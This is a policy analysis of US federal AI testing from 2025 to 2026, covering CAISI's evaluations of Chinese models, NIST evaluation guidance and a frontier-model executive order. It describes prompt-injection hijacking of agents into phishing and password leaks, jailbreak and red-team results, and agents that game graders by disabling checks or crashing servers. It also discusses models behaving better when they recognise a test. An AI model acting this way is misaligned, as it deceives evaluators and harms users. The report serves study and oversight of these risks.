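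LawAI, a legal research institute, thought all three of the AI Action Plan's recommendations on interpretability and control looked useful. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the conservative think tank AEI, listed interpretability and model behaviour among the gaps that might need more federal involvement. These judgments are compatible because the plan recommends research but does not call for developers to understand a model before selling it. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says most of the plan's safety-related ideas take the form of guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations.

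The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the best account of what followed. By 27 August 2026 the administration had produced everything that 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations called for, at least on paper, had partly carried out 54, and was still working on 9. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. It counts CAISI's evaluations among the more advanced efforts but does not mention the DARPA programme, and it is unclear whether that programme has begun.

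### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came first and covered three models from the company DeepSeek. CAISI then evaluated a Moonshot AI model in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and another DeepSeek model in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Two more reports followed in July 2026: NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All the models evaluated are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

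| Chinese model and date of report | Main American comparisons | Ability | Security and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% for GPT-5; slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one maths test | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
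| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the US frontier | No results in the report |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older | Resisted every public hijacking attack; helped with all ten exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The strongest US cyber models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 | Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

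In the hijacking tests, CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and hid an attacker's instructions in material the agent had to read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malicious software or gave away the user's passwords. NIST describes such results as "unintended, harmful actions", but the attacker does intend them, even though the user doesn't, so the test measures resistance to misuse.

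The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Analysts fit these values to all the results at once, then convert the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance.

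V4 Pro's results were uneven, which a single ability score does not show. On six of the nine benchmarks, it was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5. It was 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, which covered hacking, abstract reasoning and moving software between programming languages. CAISI had estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek's own report placed V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore accounts for much of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek.

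CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. To guard against inflated scores, it also used restricted data for one of the three hard benchmarks and kept another private, though outsiders can't check the private one for mistakes.

### Objections to the comparisons

The 2025 report's cost comparison drew criticism. CAISI had found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, objected that the comparison used the prices companies charge for online access, while anyone can install DeepSeek's models on their own machines. The article also cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis as reporting that DeepSeek had since released versions that performed as well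 at less than half the price. A cut of that size would reverse the result, because work that cost $100 on the older DeepSeek model would cost $65 on the American model and under $50 on the newer DeepSeek model.

CAISI does not seem to have replied directly, but it did publish a finding unfavourable to American companies. Its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro found the Chinese model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release.

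For its security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the public versions of the American models, including any filters that the companies run outside the model. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their makers might add online, and NIST acknowledges that tests of the online versions could give different results. The setup is fair for a company that plans to download GLM-5.2, since it would get no outside filters, but less fair as a comparison of how carefully the developers protect their users.

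The same report shows that a model's refusals can depend heavily on how a request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions about hacking that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to write working exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

The purpose of the evaluations is also open to question. Lutnick responded to the first one by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A testing body whose chief promotes one country's products needs to be especially open about its methods. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote a letter defending the published findings as helping businesses that want to avoid unsafe Chinese models. The Wilson Center has not yet found public evidence of how federal agencies use the results.

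None of these reports describes a search for backdoors, although Lutnick's statement had made that one of CAISI's tasks.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements let the government evaluate models before release and continue testing them afterwards. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Meta and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, were not among these five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part.

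CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024. The total shows that companies did hand over models, but not how long each test took, what it covered or whether a developer changed anything afterwards.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. If a model with normal safeguards refuses to design a weapon, testers can't tell whether it could have done so. Removing the refusals lets them measure that ability, and so the danger if someone later gets past the safeguards. But to test for unintended behaviour, they need the version that customers will use, because training a model to refuse may also change what it does without being asked.

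Experts from across the government can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testers can therefore use secret knowledge about weapons, but the public will never see the results of the classified tests.

Participation remains voluntary. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release or duty to fix what testers find. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its site. The old link first gave an error message and later led to CAISI's website.

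### Whether testing for accidents gave way to security

Carvao interpreted the June 2025 change as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as a new name for an institute that kept its core mission. By May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described the White House as moving back toward safety.

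Carvao's reading fits the stated aims. Lutnick's statement doesn't mention accidents or the evasion of human control, both of which Biden's documents had named. It uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. The change lasted into November 2026, when the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still had nearly the same list of tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

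The centre's tests changed much less than its aims. The institute's 2024 tests and draft guidance had focused on misuse, so CAISI had little accident testing to drop. CAISI continued to test hacking, software and safeguards, and to work with its British partner. Its hijacking tests built on work the institute had begun before Trump took office, when NIST staff tried to hijack agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings that included an office and a bank.

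The institute mainly lost a mandate that it had barely begun to use. That loss was incomplete, because Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 formally stayed in force until June 2026. The Action Plan's research on control also deals with accidents, as does the centre's own study of models that cheat on agent evaluations. The main change was the new focus on competition with China. The 2024 reports had compared models to put a score in context, but CAISI's assigned tasks now include ranking the two countries.

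CAISI has published only a small share of its more than 40 evaluations, and the detailed reports described here are about Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. Its staff may have tested unreleased American models for deception or for harmful actions that nobody requested, but there is no public record of such tests.

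## Federal guidance of 2025 and 2026 on how to run an AI evaluation

CAISI keeps most of its test results private, but it has published a fair amount of advice on how to run a test, including three documents in a numbered NIST series. CAISI released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is unclear whether a final version exists yet. AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, came out as a finished report in February 2026, and NIST dates AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, to 6 March.

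None of this guidance is binding, but it could affect what the government buys. According to NIST's list of CAISI releases, the centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, evaluate AI for a shared federal platform called USAi. Unlike AI 800-1, which deals only with misuse, the newer documents are mostly about measurement in general, so an agency could use them to look for unintended behaviour or effects.

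### From the question to the report

CAISI wrote AI 800-2 for technical staff at organisations that build AI, use it or test it for others. The draft covers automated benchmarks, in which software sets the tasks and scores the answers. Its three parts deal with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

Suppose a park service wants an AI agent to answer visitors' emails and change their campsite bookings. Staff worry that when a campsite is full, the agent will cancel someone else's booking to make room for the visitor who emailed. That would satisfy the visitor, but nobody would have told the agent to do it.

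The staff first have to state what they want to measure. They can count how often the agent changes a booking without being asked, but "Is the agent good at bookings?" is too vague. As ExecutiveGov describes the draft, evaluators should state a test's purpose and the quality they mean to measure, and acknowledge when a benchmark is only a proxy for that quality. Developers often skip this step. In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST gives the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on a model's accuracy on maths problems, which is different from reasoning ability.

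Next, the staff choose the tasks. They might use 400 old emails, including many from busy weekends, because the agent has no reason to cancel a booking when the campsite is half empty. A public benchmark would cost less, but the model may have seen the answers in training. NIST's programme, launched in July 2026, avoids this problem by keeping its test data secret. However, it will start with models that interpret both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, so it would be of little help to the park service.

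The staff then decide which version of the model to test, what instructions and tools to give it, and how many steps it may take. They give the model a copy of the booking system so that no real visitor loses a place. It's best to write all of this down before the first run, because otherwise someone can keep adjusting the settings until the result looks good.

Testers run each email several times, since an agent can act differently on the same request, and keep a full record of the agent's actions. To score a run, software compares the bookings before and after, which is more reliable than asking the agent whether it cancelled anything.

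Finally, they analyse the results and report them with the number of tasks and runs, the settings, the margin of error and anything they didn't test. If they reported only "97% accurate", readers could not tell whether the 12 errors among the 400 emails were wrongly cancelled bookings.

A separate NIST draft, AI 200-2, is for organisations that prefer to design a test around their own needs. It sets out a four-stage method for building a customised assessment, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates standards work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on the draft from August to October.

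The guidance covers red-teaming in less detail. CAISI and its foreign counterparts compare methods through an international network, whose July best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out red-teaming, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out tests of agents, for which it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other texts. CAISI expects to write guidelines for more types of evaluation. One of these, on measuring uplift, is in draft, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

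### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on similar tasks

If the booking agent handles 80% of the 400 emails correctly, that figure could be an estimate of its accuracy on these particular emails, which CAISI calls benchmark accuracy, or on all emails of the same kind, which it calls generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, explains that evaluators often report a single number without deciding which they mean. The best estimate can be the same for both, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because it also depends on which emails were sampled.

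Suppose the agent always handles 200 of the emails correctly, and handles each of the other 200 correctly 60% of the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%. On a single run, chance affects only the results on the 200 harder emails, but a different sample of 400 emails might contain 185 or 215 hard ones.

With n questions and k runs of each, the standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: √(W / nk)
- generalized accuracy: √(B / n + W / nk)

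W is the variance within questions, or how much the agent's results vary on the same email. It is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for an email with a 60% success rate and zero for one with a 100% success rate, so the average is 0.12. B is the variance between questions, or how much the success rate differs from one email to another. Each email's success rate is 20 points from the mean, so B is 0.2² = 0.04. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

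| Runs of each email | Margin for these 400 emails | Margin for all similar emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.4 points | ±3.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.0 points |

Repeating the same emails soon stops helping with the second question. To get below ±2.0 points, the staff need more emails.

The choice matters when a buyer compares products. CAISI analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who reads a comparison of benchmark accuracy as a general ranking could pay more for a difference that comes from the choice of questions. "Similar" also has a narrow meaning. If all 400 emails came from summer, the wider margin covers other summer emails, but not requests to move a booking because of snow.

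CAISI recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method closely related to the exam-style scoring that CAISI later used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In CAISI's comparison, it gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The narrower margins come partly from extra assumptions, such as that difficulties follow a bell curve. The booking emails in the example would break that assumption because they fall into two separate groups. CAISI notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions.

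It can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was hardest for the 22 models, and a question's difficulty for the models had little to do with how hard its writer had thought it was. Test designers therefore can't assume that a task that looks easy to them will be easy for a model.

An average score doesn't show how consistently a model answers the same question. On another benchmark, the models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They tended to get a given table question either right or wrong every time, but were more likely to answer the same question about an argument differently on different runs. The park service could manage the first pattern by sending the difficult kinds of email to staff, but with the second it wouldn't know which emails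 to send.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on capabilities and that accuracy alone is not enough, because a buyer also needs to know how reliable an agent is. AI 800-3 already provides some of the statistics for measuring reliability. NIST could easily add a recommendation to AI 800-2 that evaluators report how consistent a system is as well as how accurate it is.

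### What a clean record can prove

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare and serious failures. If the agent completes 300 independent runs without cancelling a booking by mistake, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 100 by the 3/n rule.

If the park service handles a million emails a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean 10,000 wrongly cancelled bookings. The true number might be zero, but 300 clean runs can't rule out 10,000. To lower the upper bound to ten bookings a year, the staff would need 300,000 clean runs, which would take a person 10,000 hours to check at two minutes each.

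Even the bound of 1 in 100 depends on conditions that a real test may not meet:

- **The runs must be independent.** If the 300 runs are really 30 emails repeated ten times, and the agent always treats the same email the same way, the staff have only 30 independent trials. The bound rises to about 1 in 10.
- **The scoring must catch failures.** If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 50.
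- **The record must be clean.** With a single failure in 300 runs, the bound is about 1 in 63.

A low bound is also no use if the failure happens only in a situation the test left out. The staff might learn more from 100 emails about full campsites than from another 10,000 about ordinary weekends.

### Attackers who adapt

The results of a hijacking test depend heavily on the testers' skill, because the testers choose inputs to make failure likely. NIST's *Technical Blog* describes a January 2025 study that measured this effect. CAISI's staff used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test agents based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents came across an attacker's hidden instructions while doing ordinary work for their users, as in CAISI's later tests of DeepSeek's models.

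This model had resisted known attacks much better than the previous Sonnet, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. American and British red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured success on another, so the increase wasn't just due to fitting the attacks to the test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, though the red-teamers hadn't designed them for those settings.

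A buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have thought the agent fairly safe. The model is now two years old, so neither figure is much use for judging current products. But the gap between them is a good reason to distrust any security score based only on attacks the developer could have prepared for.

The testers also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, and repeating those helped little. CAISI's breakdown by task confirms large differences. The average is also a poor guide to danger because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a large amount of the user's data.

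In a later competition with far more people, Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited the public to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and CAISI helped analyse the data. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts, with at least one success against every model.

Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success doesn't mean that a model is easy to hijack. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. Testers with a limited budget could therefore start with attacks that have succeeded against a robust model.

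Both studies, like the DeepSeek tests, measured resistance to misuse. The booking agent could pass them all and still cause an unintended outcome, such as cancelling a stranger's reservation.

### Agents that cheat on their tests

CAISI found better evidence of unintended behaviour in the records of its own past agent evaluations, which its staff searched for cheating with an AI tool they had built. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test was meant to measure and how the testers built it. They divide it into two types. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have been able to look. In "grader gaming", it gets a good score from the automatic scoring system without doing the intended task.

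| Test | What some agents did | Type | Share of records with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Looked up answers online | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Consulted or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
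| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

Most of these rates are low, but the true rates may be higher because the tool may have missed cases. The last rate could easily distort a comparison. If agents solved 30% of the tasks in that test, cheating would account for about a sixth of their successes.

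Agents have more ways to cheat than chatbots do because, as NIST explains, a model that can run code or use the internet can find many solutions that the test's designers never thought of. NIST also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. If 0.3% of records contain cheating, someone who reads 100 at random has a 74% chance of finding none. If 4.8% do, the chance is under 1%.

Hamin and Edelman recommend using AI tools to help people review the records, closing loopholes in the tasks, and telling the agent clearly what it may not do. They also want evaluators to agree on the rules for each benchmark, so that one laboratory doesn't allow internet searches that another forbids.

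This is good advice for anyone who wants an accurate score. But loopholes can also be useful, because an agent that disables a check in order to pass shows something about how it might behave in actual use. If testers close every loophole and forbid cheating in the instructions, they learn less about what the agent does when nobody has thought to forbid cheating. They could run two versions of the test, one to measure skill and one with the loopholes left in to count how often the agent uses them.

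CAISI's staff used these tests to measure skill at hacking and programming, and found the cheating by later reading the records. Other evaluators could check the records of tests they have already run in the same way.

By autumn 2026, federal guidance also covered more serious cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents break their operators' controls during training, testing or use. Its definition of these incidents includes only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes hijacked agents. This makes it one of the few federal documents that clearly separate unintended behaviour from misuse.

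### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to catch, so the park service would have to look for them in real use. AI 800-4 deals with this stage. According to NIST, CAISI held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the research literature. Airia's *NIST AI 800-4* (2026) reports that more than 200 experts took part, including staff from over ten federal agencies, and that the review covered 87 papers.

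The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the booking agent, functionality would include wrongly cancelled bookings, operations would include whether the service is running, and human factors would include whether staff still read the agent's replies before they go out. An unintended effect, such as worse service for visitors who write in Spanish, could easily not belong clearly to any one category, so someone needs to be responsible for checking for such effects.

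AI 800-4, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), mainly describes what makes monitoring difficult. It identifies gaps, barriers and open questions, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, but it does not provide that guidance. M-25-21 already requires agencies to monitor their high-impact AI, although NIST has not yet settled the methods for doing so.

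The park service could begin with wrongly cancelled bookings, which staff can notice when a visitor arrives to find someone else's tent on the pitch. If staff record each case and check whether the agent caused it, they will have a count after the first busy month. Many other failures leave no such trace, since a visitor who gets a wrong answer about whether dogs are allowed, for example, may stay at home.

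### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI started a programme specifically for agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the programme's aims: that people adopt agents with confidence, and that agents act securely for their users and work well with other systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* adds the aim of cementing American dominance in the technology.

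NIST's work on AI agents has three parts, according to ANSI (2026). NIST will help industry write standards for agents and promote American leadership in the international bodies that adopt them. It will support open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents communicate with other software. It will also study the security and identity of agents. Identity matters for testing and monitoring because an organisation can't trace a wrongly cancelled booking to an agent if the agent logs in with an employee's password.

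The early results were mostly requests for advice. In January, CAISI had already asked companies how they measure and improve the security of agents. It listed hijacking, backdoors and other exploits as the dangers, MeriTalk reported. Responses were due by 9 March, and comments on a NIST paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April, according to the compliance company Captain Compliance. CAISI also planned meetings, starting in April, with people in particular industries about what stops them from using agents. By then the identity work had become a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, according to slides for a NIST webinar (NIST, 2026).

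On 9 November NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102, a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It includes a new index for attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The catalogue fits the initiative's aims, but NIST does not describe it as a product of the initiative. It is unclear whether the initiative has produced a finished standard of its own.

Its stated research priorities are security and identity, so most of the work is likely to concern attackers. Some of it would also help with unintended behaviour. An agent permitted to change only the sender's booking can't cancel anyone else's, whether it misunderstood the request or an attacker hijacked it.

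### Models that notice the test

The statistics above assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, a clean record is much weaker evidence. Suppose the booking agent recognises 90% of tests and never cancels a stranger's booking in those. Only the other 10% of runs show its normal behaviour, so 300 clean runs provide about as much evidence as 30. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, or 100,000 bookings in a million emails. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs gives an upper bound.

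Neither NIST's announcement of AI 800-2 nor Hamin and Edelman's summary of cheating discusses agents that behave well because they have noticed the test. This problem is related to cheating but needs a different remedy, because cheating leaves evidence in the record, such as a disabled check, while the record of an agent that has noticed the test looks exactly like good behaviour.

Guidance on this could start by having the staff write two versions of each task, one obviously artificial, with a visitor called "Test User" and a campsite called "Campsite A", and one that looks like a normal day's email. If the agent wrongly cancelled ten bookings in 500 realistic runs and none in 500 artificial ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance, and the staff should ignore the artificial results. If they found no difference, the agent might have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators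 could also check whether the model can tell records of tests from records of real use, and report the result next to its score. When a model writes out its reasoning, they could search the reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may notice a test without writing that down.

Realism also conflicts with safety. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to limit agents' access to networks and, where possible, to set up a fresh computer for each run and discard it afterwards. These precautions are sensible with an agent that might break out of its test, but they also make the test less like an ordinary office, where the computer is full of old files and the internet works. Hamin and Edelman's advice to state the rules clearly may have the same drawback, since few real customers tell the reader of an email not to look up the answer. NIST has not yet published advice on how testers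 should weigh these aims.

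## June to November 2026: the executive order on frontier models and its unpublished framework

NIST's guidance explains how to run an evaluation, but not which models the government should see before release. Under CAISI's agreements with five companies, the last signed in May 2026, each company made that decision itself. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which selects models by their hacking ability.

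Trump had postponed the signing in May. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, while an earlier draft reportedly gave it 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The text of the order

Most of the order is about computer security, and it does not mention unintended behaviour. Agencies must strengthen their own networks and set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

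Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". NIST, which houses the government's existing testing centre, has only a consulting role.

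The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has passed the threshold. After the instruction to set the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both.

The order then describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release "to other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although many news reports describe it as 30 days before release.

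The last clause of section 3 bars officials from using the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws.

### One model's path through the process

A hypothetical company has nearly finished training a model called Larch. It plans to give Larch to a few partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

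In early January the company can ask the government whether Larch is covered, but the order sets no penalty for not asking. If it asks, officials run the classified benchmarks. Suppose Larch breaks into 70 of 100 test systems and the secret threshold is 60. The company might learn only that Larch is covered, because officials share their assessments "as appropriate".

The company can then give the government access from 30 January, 30 days before the partners get the model. It can also refuse, or offer ten days instead. The order doesn't specify which tests officials should run during this time or what happens if they find something alarming. Officials could look for both unintended behaviour and hacking skill, or for neither.

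Next, the company and the officials choose partners, perhaps a bank, a hospital group and a water utility. The partners could use Larch to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything as good. Here too, the company can decline the government's help and pick its own partners or have none.

On 1 April the company releases Larch. The order gives officials no power to stop the release, even if they discovered in February that the model could shut down a power grid.

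Events that same month suggest a real company might find it much harder to refuse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, partly because of a disputed method of bypassing their safeguards. The models were unavailable for 19 days. Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model".

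Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a system of "soft compliance". She told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). There are only two cases, and OpenAI was responding to a request. But a company that declines every step for Larch now has to consider that the Commerce Department could restrict the model anyway.

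### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the final text differed from the draft.

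Officials went through the framework with invited companies at the White House on 4 August. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, along with the three companies that had seen the draft. The public and companies that weren't invited got no details. The available information comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it, mostly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

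| Subject | Executive order | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Version to submit | A model "under development" | As close to release as possible |
| Protection during the review | "Appropriate" requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
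| Reviewers | The NSA director makes the "determination" | Officials from several offices |
| Trusted partners | Chosen by the company and the government together | Unknown |

Nolan thinks the limits on access may apply to a developer's own staff. If so, they would also restrict the company's internal use of a model before release. Earlier proposals often did not cover internal use, although an agent can do damage inside its developer's network as easily as anywhere else.

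The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds. Developers can't recall these models after release, so testing them beforehand matters more than it does for closed models. A better reason for excluding them is that they were still less capable than the best American models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. That reason weakens as the gap closes, and Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might include open models later.

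The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Mitchell reports two other defences of the secrecy, namely national security and that the framework is still changing. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for the reasons.

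Neither defence is a very convincing reason to withhold the whole document. Officials could publish the deadlines and the procedure without revealing any hacking tests, and NIST routinely publishes drafts that it expects to change. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. It is unclear whether he received one. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

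### The testing centre loses its public voice

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Those officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the article. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

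The pause was only partial, at least at first. CAISI published two evaluations of Chinese models in July, and NIST has continued to issue guidance on testing methods. But by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Senator Budd had asked in June for publication to continue "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, so a supporter of the order could still object to the pause in publication.

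The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

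Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This fits the October report that three senior officials would move there to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters.

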